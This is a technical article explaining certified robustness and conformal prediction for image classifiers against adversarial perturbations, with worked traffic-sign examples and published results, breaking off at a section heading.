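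Hu and colleagues build a large image classifier from layers that treat all directions equally in this way. Its weight matrices are orthogonal, so they rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. An ordinary training step would destroy that property, so the method updates each matrix by a small rotation and corrects the accumulated error after every pass through the training data. Classifiers usually combine information from neighbouring parts of an image by convolution. Hu and colleagues prove that the only single-channel convolutions that preserve all distances are shifts of the image, with or without a change of sign, so their network uses shifts instead. The models have up to two billion parameters, whereas most earlier Lipschitz systems had at most 32 million.

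### Randomized smoothing

Bound propagation and Lipschitz bounds both depend on the network's internal structure. *Randomized smoothing* works for any classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define a smoothed classifier $g$ that returns the label that the base network $f$ gives most often when random noise is added to the photograph:

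$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x + \varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Each of the 3,072 numbers receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The certificate applies to the vote, $g$, so the car must use that rather than the base network's single answer.

The vote changes slowly because the noise distributions overlap. The noisy copies of the clean photograph form a cloud centred on $x$, and those of the altered photograph form a cloud of the same shape centred on $x'$. If $\sigma = 0.5$ and the alteration has length 0.14, the two clouds share about 89% of their probability. For any network, the proportion of copies read as "stop" therefore cannot differ between the two photographs by more than about 11 percentage points.

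A sharper bound comes from the actual vote. Suppose the network reads a proportion $p$ of the clean photograph's noisy copies as "stop". Cohen and colleagues look for the network that has this proportion around $x$ but loses the most votes when the cloud moves to $x'$. It turns out to be one with a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of movement, which reads "stop" on the near side and some other label on the far side. Only the noise along that one direction then matters, and it follows an ordinary bell curve. Let $\Phi$ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The boundary is at distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$, and after the move the proportion for "stop" is

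$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|x'-x\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

"Stop" keeps its majority as long as this exceeds one half, which gives the certified radius:

$$\|x'-x\|_2 < R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28 and $R \approx 0.64$. An alteration of length 0.5 could reduce the share of votes for "stop" from 90% to 61% at worst, and only one of length 0.64 or more could reduce it to 50%. This radius holds even if all the other votes go to one rival. If no rival has more than 5%, a version of the formula that uses the runner-up's share gives $R \approx 0.73$. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone, because the network with the flat boundary would be a counterexample.

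More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote, but it makes the signs harder to read. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the smoothed classifier's accuracy fell from 67% at $\sigma = 0.25$ to 44% at $\sigma = 1$. Noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ moves a photograph of 3,072 numbers by a distance of about 28, far more than the adversary can move it within the certified radius. A network trained only on clear photographs tends to fail on such noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues train the base network on them.

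### Where the failure probability comes from

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it by sampling. In their experiments, Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and 100,000 fresh copies to compute a lower confidence bound on its share of the vote. If the bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains. If the carmaker uses 10,000 copies and the network labels 9,100 of them "stop", the bound at 99.9% confidence is just over 0.90, and the radius is again about 0.64.

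At that confidence level, the random noise samples have at most a 0.1% chance of producing a certificate that does not hold for the smoothed classifier. This bound applies to any fixed photograph, whether or not an attacker has altered it, because the only randomness is in the added noise. Bound propagation and Lipschitz methods have no such failure probability, because their certificates are mathematical proofs.

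Hu and colleagues consider even a 0.1% failure rate unsuitable for security-critical uses, and add that reducing it requires many more samples. The formula suggests that they overstate the need for more samples. When all 100,000 copies agree and $\sigma = 0.5$, lowering the failure probability from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the largest certifiable radius only from about 1.91 to about 1.82. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that certified accuracy hardly depended on the failure probability.

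The number of samples matters more. With 1,000 unanimous copies, the largest radius drops to about 1.23, and certifying one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds on 2019 hardware. Recent work often uses a few thousand copies or looks for substitutes that need less computation. Predicting without a certificate requires even fewer copies. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds, but the procedure abstained on 12% of photographs because the vote was too close, compared with 1% with 10,000 copies.

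### Certifying the photograph that arrives

Researchers usually measure certificates on clean test images, but the car's computer has only the photograph $\tilde x$ that reaches it. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe the usual rule, which is to compute the certificate for $\tilde x$, use the prediction if the certificate succeeds, and abstain otherwise. This protects the car only if the certified region around $\tilde x$ contains the clean photograph. The network then gives both photographs the same label, so the tampering has not changed it.

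With norm balls this works automatically, since $\tilde x$ is as far from $x$ as $x$ is from $\tilde x$. It can fail for other threat models. Suppose the malicious software can only darken pixels, to imitate dirt on the lens. The clean photograph is then brighter than the one that arrives, so a certificate that covers darker versions of $\tilde x$ is useless. The certificate has to cover the *inverse ball*, which contains every clean input from which the adversary could have produced $\tilde x$:

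$$B^{-1}(\tilde x) = \{\, x : \tilde x \in B(x) \,\}$$

An adversary who cannot change the label may still be able to make the car abstain. The radii from the Lipschitz and smoothing formulas fall by at most the distance that the adversary moves the photograph. If the clean photograph has a certified radius of 0.20 and the adversary moves it by 0.14, the radius at $\tilde x$ could be as low as 0.06. The label would be unchanged, but the car requires a radius of 0.14, so it would reject the photograph. The clean photograph needs a radius of 0.28 to guarantee, apart from sampling error, that the car accepts it after any change of up to 0.14. A certified ratio measured on clean photographs at radius $r$ can therefore overstate how many photographs the car would accept under attack, and the ratio at $2r$ is safer to use.

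### What current systems certify

Zargarbashi and colleagues tabulate smoothing results for two ImageNet systems with $\sigma = 0.5$. ResNet-50 is a common convolutional network, which they run on 2,000 noisy copies per photograph. The other system removes the noise with a diffusion model, passes the result to a large vision transformer, and uses 10,000 copies. The LipNeXt figures come from Hu and colleagues, who trained a separate model for each radius. All radii are in the $\ell_2$ norm:

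| System | Radius | Certified ratio | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, smoothing | 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% |
| ResNet-50, smoothing | 0.25 | 64.9% | 53.6% |
| ResNet-50, smoothing | 0.50 | 54.7% | 47.6% |
| ResNet-50, smoothing | 0.75 | 45.5% | 41.1% |
| Vision transformer, smoothing | 0.25 | 79.0% | 55.2% |
| Vision transformer, smoothing | 0.50 | 68.4% | 51.6% |
| Vision transformer, smoothing | 0.75 | 59.8% | 48.2% |
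| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 0.14 | not reported | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 1.00 | not reported | 22.4% |

The certified ratio is the share of photographs that receive a certificate, and certified accuracy is the share that receive one and also have the right label. Both are estimated from a sample of test images. For the abstaining car, the doubling rule means that a ResNet-50 facing attacks of up to 0.25 could be relied on to accept 54.7% of photographs, not 64.9%.

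LipNeXt improves on a Lipschitz network from 2023 that reached 35.0% at radius 0.14, but it remains well below smoothing on ImageNet. Cohen and colleagues had already reached 37% at radius 1 with smoothing in 2019. However, LipNeXt needs only one run of the network, and its certificates have no sampling error. A carmaker's choice between the two depends mostly on whether the car has time for thousands of runs per photograph.

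Lipschitz networks do much better on small images. CIFAR-10 contains everyday photographs in ten categories, each 32 by 32 pixels like the carmaker's images. A LipNeXt model with 512 million parameters, trained with extra synthetic images, classifies 92.7% of the test set correctly and has a certified accuracy of 81.7% at radius 36/255, or about 0.14. At three times that radius, certified accuracy is 55.8%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, the corresponding figures are 63.6%, 55.2% and 28.3%. These figures don't predict the results for a carmaker with 40 kinds of sign, because signs, unlike cats and dogs, are designed to be easy to tell apart.

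A radius of 0.14 is also very small. An adversary limited to it can change one of the 3,072 numbers by 36 of the 255 steps between black and full colour, or all of them by about two-thirds of a step. Certificates of this size cover some very fine tampering, but they don't cover many larger changes that a person would still overlook.

### The case that certificates do not yet give security

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness may currently amount to "security theater", and not only because its vocabulary is misleading. A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. In one of their examples, a classifier gives every input the same label with a vote share of 0.75. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the smoothing formula certifies the label of every photograph at radius 0.34, even though nearly all the labels are wrong.

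Real systems have the same problem to a lesser degree. At radius 0.25, the vision transformer in the table certifies 79.0% of photographs but labels only 55.2% correctly with a certificate, so about 24 in every 100 photographs receive a certificate for a wrong label. Certified accuracy is useful for comparing systems on labelled test data because it counts only certified labels that are correct. If the 40 signs were equally common, the constant classifier would have a certified accuracy of 2.5%, and buyers would reject it. But certified accuracy does not help with an individual photograph on the road, where the car has no correct label to check the prediction against.

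A certificate doesn't show whether someone has already attacked the input. Suppose an adversary moves a "stop" photograph by a distance of 1.0, far into the region that the network classifies as "no entry". The car then computes a valid certificate of radius 0.5 for "no entry", the label that the adversary wanted.

The inverse-ball argument answers this as long as the adversary's change is no larger than the certified radius, since the clean photograph would then have to be "no entry" as well. Cullen and colleagues accept this, but it is still disputed whether a deployer can ever know that attackers will stay within that radius. It seems doubtful that the carmaker can. Attackers keep their changes small so that people won't notice them, but no person inspects the images inside a moving car. Malicious software that can change a pixel by one step can presumably change it by fifty. Norm-bounded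 certificates are easier to justify where something else limits the change, such as a human reviewer or a filter that rejects visibly altered files.

Cullen and colleagues add that certified radii can help an attacker by showing where searching for an adversarial example is pointless. They recommend giving only trusted users access to the radii. An attacker with a full copy of the network can compute the radii anyway, so keeping them secret helps only against attackers without one. The guarantee inside the ball holds whether or not the radii are secret.

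Their remaining technical objection concerns the shape of the ball, since stickers and rotations fall outside the usual norm balls. Even switching norms can make the certified radius too small to be useful. An $\ell_2$ certificate of radius $R$ on an input of $d$ numbers guarantees an $\ell_\infty$ radius of only $R/\sqrt{d}$. For the carmaker's photographs, $R = 0.64$ becomes about 0.0115, which still covers the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 0.01. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet networks, it becomes 0.0016, which is less than half a colour step.

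This limitation comes from the chosen threat model, and the carmaker can choose another. A sticker five pixels square in a known place can change 75 numbers to any value from 0 to 1 and leaves the rest fixed. The possible inputs form a box, so bound propagation applies directly. The sticker could be in 784 places, so the carmaker would need 784 such proofs per photograph. For rotations, it could divide the permitted angles into short intervals and enclose the images in each interval in a box. The competition's problem format already allows a property to cover several boxes. But the boxes for stickers and rotations are much larger than the usual norm balls, and the bounds may be too loose to prove anything. Each proof would also cover only the stickers or rotations the carmaker had thought of.

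Cullen and colleagues agree in principle that partial protection is better than none, but they repeat their warning about complacent deployers. They support it by comparison with differential privacy, where companies can use a formal guarantee as advertising, and they offer no observations of people who deploy certified models. Their technical objections are mathematically sound, but their prediction about complacency is a plausible conjecture.

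### From the proof to the car's computer

Certification proofs usually treat the network's numbers as exact, but computers round them. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. The deployed network therefore differs slightly from the function in the proof, and its output can depend on the order in which the chip adds numbers. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) pointed out that these errors can invalidate a verifier's guarantee and presented a way to search for inputs where the guarantee fails.

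Some verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, but Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this isn't enough. A verifier may correctly bound the network's output in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network's output also depends on the chip, the numerical precision and the order of operations. They built networks that detect such features of the deployment environment and change their behavior accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

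Those networks were built to deceive, but in a network the carmaker trained itself, rounding errors are normally tiny and matter mainly for photographs that only just qualify for a certificate. A carmaker that buys its network from a supplier it does not trust has more reason to worry.

The competition's organisers faced the same problem. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another produced an accepted counterexample to it. In 2026 the input had to satisfy the limits exactly. If the network's output missed the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earned its points, but the organisers did not use the result to penalise a tool that had proved the opposite. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the reference program that checks the counterexamples also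 rounds its numbers.

The 2020 paper recommends that verifiers model the deployed arithmetic accurately, or that developers use quantized networks, whose restricted number formats avoid floating-point error. Modelling the arithmetic takes a lot of computation, and Szász and colleagues argue that bounding the deployed output is significantly harder computationally than bounding the exact one. Floating-point error also affects Lipschitz methods, since a computer can store an orthogonal matrix only approximately. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses this case. Until such methods are standard, the carmaker can at least run the verifier with the precision and software that the car uses, and reject certificates whose margin is smaller than the rounding error it expects.

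## Why neither guarantee implies the other

The carmaker can run both methods on the same network, using the conformal threshold from the 999 photographs and a certificate for each photograph that arrives. But good results with one method don't imply good results with the other, because the two guarantees concern different events and different inputs:

| | Conformal prediction | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
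| Event | The prediction set contains the true label | The predicted label stays the same |
| Inputs covered | One new honest draw, on average | Every point in the ball around one given input |
| Source of randomness | The draw of the calibration photographs and the new one | None, or the noise that smoothing adds |
| True labels | Needed for the calibration photographs | Not needed |
| Main assumption | Exchangeability | The change stays inside the ball |

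A certificate cannot imply that a prediction is right, because it does not depend on the true labels. Suppose the authorities reassigned the meanings of the 40 signs so that each sign took the meaning of another. The network would not change, so every certificate would still hold, but every prediction that had been right would now be wrong.

Coverage cannot imply robustness, because coverage is an average and adversarial images are too rare among ordinary photographs to affect it. It would be about 90% whatever the prediction sets for adversarial images contained.

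### Two classifiers that prove it

A certificate does not guarantee any minimum accuracy, however large its radius. Cullen and colleagues describe a constant classifier, and a version of it that gives "stop" a probability of 1 for every photograph has a certificate at every radius and in every norm. If there are 40 equally common signs, this classifier is wrong 97.5% of the time.

Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee still holds for this network, but the prediction sets are useless. The true label scores 0 for stop signs and 1 for all other signs, so the 900th smallest calibration score is 1 and every prediction set contains all 40 labels, which makes coverage 100%.

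*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of the opposite case. The input is a single number, distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. Stripes of width $\varepsilon$ divide this range, and the true label alternates from one stripe to the next, for example between "stop" and "no entry". With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, there are 100 stripes. A classifier that has learned the stripes perfectly makes no errors on unaltered inputs, but an adversary who can move the input by up to $\varepsilon$ can always move it into a stripe with the other label.

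To add conformal prediction, suppose the network gives the correct label a probability of 1 at the centre of each stripe, falling linearly to 0.5 at the edges. The true label's score is then spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the threshold for $\alpha = 0.1$ is about 0.45, and coverage is exactly 90% by the rank argument. The adversary shifts each input by one stripe width, to the same position in a neighbouring stripe. The original label scores at least 0.5 there, which is above the threshold, so the prediction set never contains it and coverage falls to zero.

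Coverage can fall to zero even when the sign itself stays the same. In the example above, the adversary arguably changes the sign, since an input in a "stop" stripe really is a stop sign. This changes if the striped number is one faint corner pixel and the other 3,071 numbers form a clear picture of the sign. In unaltered photographs the corner pixel happens to follow the stripes, and the network has learned to use only that pixel. Coverage is again 90% on unaltered data and falls to zero when the adversary changes the pixel by 0.01, although anyone looking at the photograph can see the same sign.

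### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang and colleagues use their example to motivate a formula that separates misreading from tampering. *Robust error* is the probability that an honest photograph has at least one version in its perturbation ball that the network gets wrong. It is the sum of two parts:

$$\underbrace{P\big(\exists\, x' \in B(X): f(x') \ne Y\big)}_{\text{robust error}} = \underbrace{P\big(f(X) \ne Y\big)}_{\text{natural error}} + \underbrace{P\big(f(X) = Y,\ \exists\, x' \in B(X): f(x') \ne Y\big)}_{\text{boundary error}}$$

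The proof has two cases. If the network misclassifies the clean photograph, the ball contains an error, because the clean photograph is in the ball. If the network classifies the clean photograph correctly, the ball contains an error only if the network gives some altered version in it a different label. The two cases cannot both occur, so their probabilities add. Zhang and colleagues state the formula for two labels, but the same reasoning works for 40.

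In the striped example, the two classifiers have opposite kinds of error:

| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned the stripes perfectly | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives every input the same label | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The constant classifier has the lower robust error even though it ignores its input. Zhang and colleagues built a training method, TRADES, that minimizes a stand-in for each kind of error, with an adjustable weight between them. In the striped example, changing that weight from one extreme to the other changes the solution from the perfect classifier to the constant one.

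A certificate can only limit boundary error. If the network classifies the clean photograph of a "limit 50" sign as "limit 80", a certificate for "limit 80" does not reduce the natural error.

The two kinds of error can still be linked for a particular source of data. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) describe an earlier result for one artificial high-dimensional data set. Even a small natural error rate on that data set meant that unperturbed inputs lay close to an error. Trained networks were already nearly as robust in the $\ell_2$ norm as their error rate allowed, so making them much more robust required reducing natural error. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues add that nobody had shown such a tight link for image data.

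### Accuracy and certified ratio do not combine

Multiplying a network's accuracy by its certified ratio gives the share of photographs on which it is both right and certified only if certificates are equally common among right and wrong predictions. Suppose a supplier reports an accuracy of 0.90 and a certified ratio of 0.70. The carmaker can't conclude from these two figures alone that the network is both right and certified on 63% of photographs.

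Out of 1,000 test photographs, the network reads 900 correctly and 700 receive certificates. If all 100 misread photographs are among the 700, then 600 are both correct and certified. If none of them are, all 700 are. Certified accuracy can therefore be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.70. In general, for accuracy $a$ and certified ratio $c$,

$$\max(0,\; a + c - 1) \;\le\; \text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \min(a, c)$$

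This uncertainty also affects the robust error, which is at most one minus the certified accuracy. Here that limit is 0.30 in the best case and 0.40 in the worst. Natural error accounts for 0.10 of it, so boundary error could be as high as 0.20 or 0.30, respectively. The true boundary error may be lower, because certification methods are usually incomplete.

The range can be much wider. The smoothed ResNet-50 that Zargarbashi and colleagues tested on ImageNet correctly classified 60.0% of photographs, counting abstentions as errors, and had a certified ratio of 45.5% at radius 0.75. These two figures are consistent with any certified accuracy from 5.5% to 45.5%. The measured value was 41.1%.

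Correct predictions received certificates more often than wrong ones. The prediction was right for 76% of the photographs on which the vote had a clear winner, 80% of those with a certificate at radius 0.14, and 90% of those with one at radius 0.75. So on unaltered photographs, a large certified radius is some evidence that the prediction is right. But these results come from one network, and the constant classifier shows that the pattern need not hold for another.

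### A certified label does not protect the prediction set

The carmaker might certify the network's top label and assume that the prediction set is then safe as well. Suppose the clean photograph shows a "limit 50" sign, and the adversary makes a change within the certified radius:

| Label | Clean photograph | Altered photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Limit 80 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Limit 50 (true) | 0.30 | 0.05 |
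| All others together | 0.15 | 0.10 |

With the earlier threshold of 0.80, a label needs a probability of at least 0.20 to enter the set. The set is {limit 80, limit 50} for the clean photograph and {limit 80} for the altered one. The top label is "limit 80" both times, so the certificate holds, but the second set excludes the true label, "limit 50". Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, describe this as a change in the adversary's goal, from changing an ordinary classifier's predicted label to excluding the true label from a conformal prediction set.

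A correct label can drop out of the prediction set even while it remains the top label. Suppose the network gives "stop" 0.60 on the clean photograph and 0.18 on the altered one, with no other label above 0.17. "Stop" is still the top label, but the set is empty. An attack can also change the predicted label without changing the set, for example by swapping the top two labels' scores of 0.48 and 0.45.

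Randomized smoothing reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. Suppose the carmaker uses vote shares as its probabilities, with $\sigma = 0.5$, and the clean shares are 0.70 for "limit 80" and 0.30 for "limit 50". The certified radius for "limit 80" is about 0.26. By the formula for how fast a vote share can change, an alteration of that length can reduce the share for "limit 50" to about 0.15. This is higher than 0.05 but still below 0.20, so the true label can leave the set while the alteration is within the certified radius. To protect the set, the carmaker needs a bound on every label's score. The robust conformal methods in the next section use such bounds.

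### Certified accuracy is itself an average

Each certificate applies to a single photograph, but certified accuracy is a property of the source of the photographs. Gilmer and colleagues make this point about the usual measure of robustness, which they call "an expectation over the data distribution, not a worst case guarantee". Like coverage, certified accuracy requires photographs drawn fairly from that source and correct labels, and the carmaker can only estimate it.

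Suppose the carmaker tests 1,000 independently drawn photographs, and 512 are both classified correctly and certified at the chosen radius. The estimated certified accuracy is 51.2%, and the exact 95% binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval runs from 48.1% to 54.3%. If the true rate were at the lower end, 2.5% of such tests would give 512 or more successes, and if it were at the upper end, 2.5% would give 512 or fewer. Zargarbashi and colleagues evaluated their ImageNet certificates on about 2,000 photographs, so their certified accuracies are uncertain by roughly two percentage points either way.

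The interval allows for the luck of the draw but not for a change in the source. Say the test contained 900 daytime photographs with 495 successes and 100 night-time ones with 17:

$$0.9 \times 0.55 + 0.1 \times 0.17 = 0.512$$

If half the photographs in December are taken at night, certified accuracy falls to 36%, far below the interval, even though neither the network nor its performance by day or by night has changed. The certificates the car computes in December are as valid as those from June, but there are fewer of them, or more of them are for wrong labels.

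Differences this large between kinds of image do occur. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested an approximation to a smoothing certificate that takes less computation, described in a later section, on the ten categories of CIFAR-10. At radius 0.12, it accepted 67.7% of car images but only 23.0% of cat images. Anyone who can influence which images arrive can therefore change the overall acceptance rate without altering any pixels.

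### The adversary who only chooses

An adversary does not have to alter anything. Suppose the prediction sets cover 95% of photographs at a rate of 94%, and the remaining 5%, perhaps worn signs in low sun, at a rate of 14%:

$$0.95 \times 0.94 + 0.05 \times 0.14 = 0.90$$

Marginal coverage is 90%, as the carmaker was promised. An attacker who submits only photographs from the 5% group sees coverage of 14%.

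The conformal guarantee does not exclude this, because selected photographs are no longer exchangeable with the calibration photographs. The most that marginal coverage can offer a group $G$ is

$$P(\text{miss} \mid G) \le \frac{\alpha}{P(G)}$$

since the misses in the group cannot outnumber all the misses. For a group that makes up 20% of photographs, this limits the miss rate to 50%. For any group of 10% or less the bound is 1 or more, so coverage there could be zero. An attacker with a copy of the network can narrow the group down to a single photograph that fails.

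A certificate does not help either, because the adversary leaves the photograph unchanged. A change of length zero lies inside every ball, so the certificate is valid and the adversary stays within the threat model. If the network misclassifies the photograph, the certificate only shows that it would also misclassify similar ones. In the terms used by Zhang and colleagues, this adversary exploits natural error, and certificates limit only boundary error.

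Gilmer and colleagues call the simplest version the *test set attack*. The adversary submits an ordinary photograph and hopes that the network gets it wrong. They found that every defence they surveyed was open to this attack, because each had some reported errors on its test set. An attacker can also keep trying new photographs. If coverage is 90% and the photographs are independent, there is about a 90% chance that at least one of 22 random photographs gets a prediction set that omits the correct label. The attacker could photograph stop signs around a city, run each picture through a copy of the network, find a sign that fails, and mount it at a junction of their choice.

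Whether finding a natural input that the classifier gets wrong counts as an adversarial attack depends on the definition. Gilmer and colleagues count any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, and they distinguish attackers who can choose the starting point from those who must work with a random draw. Nearly all the defence papers they surveyed, well over fifty, assumed a random draw. *MagNet* (2017), which presents one such defence, acknowledges that an attacker could look for natural inputs that the classifier gets wrong, but counts only artificially generated inputs as adversarial. That is a legitimate way to narrow a research problem, but a real attacker could still use natural inputs.

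Natural photographs that are hard to classify are easy to find. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected 7,500 of them. They downloaded photographs for 200 ImageNet categories, kept those that a pair of ResNet-50 networks got wrong, and removed any for which either network gave the correct category a probability above 0.15. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed this filter. An automatic step to reduce the repetition of similar mistakes left 1,452, and the researchers chose 80 clear ones by hand. Because the carmaker's threshold requires a probability of at least 0.20, neither network's prediction set would contain the true label for any photograph that passed the filter.

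Networks that weren't used to select the photographs also did badly on them. DenseNet-121, which has a different design, got about 2% of them right, whereas ordinary classifiers usually score 90% or more on standard photographs of the same categories. The researchers estimated human accuracy on the hard photographs at about 90%. Newer networks may do much better than those tested then. But because photographs that are hard for one network are often hard for another, an attacker may not need a copy of the carmaker's network and could use any similar public one to find hard photographs.

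Hendrycks and colleagues looked for causes in the tens of thousands of candidates they had viewed, and noticed that networks relied too heavily on colour, texture and background, for instance by associating hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. *Err on the Side of Texture* (2024) hypothesises that a bias towards texture alone is enough to produce natural adversarial examples. If this is right, many of these errors should be stable under small perturbations, because a slight change to the pixels leaves the misleading texture in place. Such photographs could then receive certificates for the wrong label.

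Making a network more robust can help an adversary who only chooses among unmodified inputs. Many of the defences that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed increased errors on ordinary test data, which made the defended networks more vulnerable to the test set attack than undefended ones. Randomized smoothing with heavy noise has the same drawback. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a rise in test error should count as a loss of security unless there is an argument to the contrary.

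Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagrees in a separate subsection. He argues that the number of errors matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, so an attack that finds an error near almost any photograph in one step is worse than a few scattered errors that take a long search to find. He would choose between networks by estimating how often attackers will be present. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a defended network was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers using the assumed method were present at least 7.1% of the time. The carmaker's estimate would have to separate attackers who can alter the camera's images from those who can only choose what the camera sees, because a certificate protects only against the first group.

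## Conformal sets under attack: how coverage is lost and restored

As the previous section showed, a small alteration to a photograph can push the true label's score above 0.80, the threshold the carmaker set using clean photographs. The prediction set then omits the true label, and the car cannot distinguish this set from one that contains it.

### How far coverage falls

Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, measured the loss. They calibrated on clean images for 90% coverage and then attacked every test image with projected gradient descent. This attack takes many small steps, each in a direction that increases the network's error, and pulls the image back into the ball whenever a step leaves it. On CIFAR-10, with a common network called VGG-19, coverage fell from 90% to about 30%. Networks of the ResNet family gave similar results, averaged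 over 50 random divisions of the data into calibration and test halves:

| Images | $\ell_2$ radius | Coverage under attack, ordinary score | Coverage under attack, smoothed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.125 | 27.27% | 86.78% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.125 | 29.24% | 87.10% |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 38.02% | 88.12% |

The last column shows results with each score averaged over noisy copies of the image and a network trained on noisy images. The threshold was not adjusted for the attack, which was also changed to one designed for smoothed classifiers. Smoothing recovered most of the lost coverage, but only against this attack, and a better one could lower coverage further.

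The loss of coverage depends heavily on the radius. A radius of 0.125 allows the adversary to change about 1,000 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 colour values by one step each. At radius 0.03, which allows only 58 such changes, *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) still reports 87.8% coverage. It reports about 89% at radius 0.02 on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which has 200 categories. The two teams attacked different networks, so the radius may not explain the whole difference.

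Jeary and colleagues also tested networks that predict the total reward simulated agents will collect from a given starting position. In one task, coverage fell from 87.1% when the adversary could change each input number by 0.01 to 74.5% when it could change each by 0.04. The prediction intervals hardly lengthened, so a user watching only their length would not have noticed the loss.

Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, helps. Liu and others reported in 2024 that without it, conformal methods do not give informative sets under the usual $\ell_\infty$ attacks. But adversarial training does not restore the guarantee, because an attacked photograph is still not exchangeable with clean calibration photographs. The carmaker could attack its own 999 photographs before calibrating, which would make them exchangeable with the new one if the adversary used the same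 attack. A guarantee against every attack needs a bound on what any alteration within the ball can do.

### Loosening the threshold

Suppose the carmaker can prove that no alteration within the ball raises any label's score by more than some number $M$:

$$s(x', y) \le s(x, y) + M \quad \text{for every } x' \in B(x) \text{ and every label } y$$

The repair is to add $M$ to the threshold:

$$C_{\text{rob}}(x') = \{\, y : s(x', y) \le \hat q + M \,\}$$

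The proof takes three steps. If the ordinary set for the clean photograph $X$ contains the true label $Y$, then $s(X,Y) \le \hat q$. Whichever altered version $x'$ the adversary sends, $s(x',Y)$ is then at most $\hat q + M$. The loosened set for $x'$ therefore contains $Y$ as well. Since the ordinary set for an honest clean photograph contains $Y$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$,

$$P\big(Y \in C_{\text{rob}}(x') \text{ for every } x' \in B(X)\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

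This property is called *robust coverage*. It holds even if the adversary knows the network, the calibration photographs, the threshold and the true label, because the reasoning applies to all altered versions at once.

The clean photograph must still be exchangeable with the calibration data, since the proof starts from the ordinary guarantee for that photograph. The previous section described a group of worn signs in low sun on which ordinary sets had coverage of only 14%. If an attacker picks a clean photograph from that group and then alters it, the proof guarantees coverage of at least 14%, not 90%. Gendler and colleagues warn that their guarantee depends on exchangeable clean data and on a correct limit for the attack. Robust coverage is also still marginal. Even without an attack, up to a tenth of exchangeable photographs may get a set that lacks the true label.

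$M$ can vary between photographs. In *test-time* robustness, the car searches the inverse ball around the photograph it receives to find the lowest score each label could have had on the clean photograph. It then compares that score with the ordinary threshold.

*Calibration-time* robustness allows for the attack in advance. The carmaker replaces each calibration score with the highest score the true label could reach in that photograph's ball, and takes the 900th smallest of these worst-case scores as the threshold. The new photograph's worst-case score is exchangeable with the other 999, so it lies at or below the threshold with probability at least 0.9. The score the car observes cannot exceed this worst case, so it meets the threshold with at least the same probability. The car can therefore use ordinary scores on the road, but the carmaker has to recalibrate to change the radius.

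Loosening can only add labels, so a robust set always contains the ordinary set for the same photograph. The methods below differ mainly in how tightly they bound the score, and a loose bound can put all 40 labels in the set.

### Bounds from noisy copies

Gendler and colleagues introduced the first of these methods, *randomly smoothed conformal prediction*, or RSCP. It averages a label's score, which must lie between 0 and 1, over noisy copies of the photograph and passes the average through the inverse normal distribution function:

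$$\tilde s(x, y) = \Phi^{-1}\big(E[\,s(x+\varepsilon, y)\,]\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The argument behind the smoothing certificate shows that moving the photograph by a distance $r$ changes $\tilde s$ by at most $r/\sigma$, so $M = r/\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $r = 0.25$, $M$ is 0.5. Suppose the carmaker's threshold for the averaged score is 0.80. Then $\Phi^{-1}(0.80)$ is about 0.84, adding 0.5 gives 1.34, and converting back gives 0.91. A label now enters the set if its average probability is at least 0.09, instead of 0.20.

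More noise reduces the shift but gives true labels worse scores. Gendler and colleagues found that $\sigma = 2r$ worked well, which gives a shift of 0.5 at any radius. They used 256 noisy copies per image for CIFAR and 64 for ImageNet. Coverage under attack was slightly above 90% on all three datasets.

#### The missing correction

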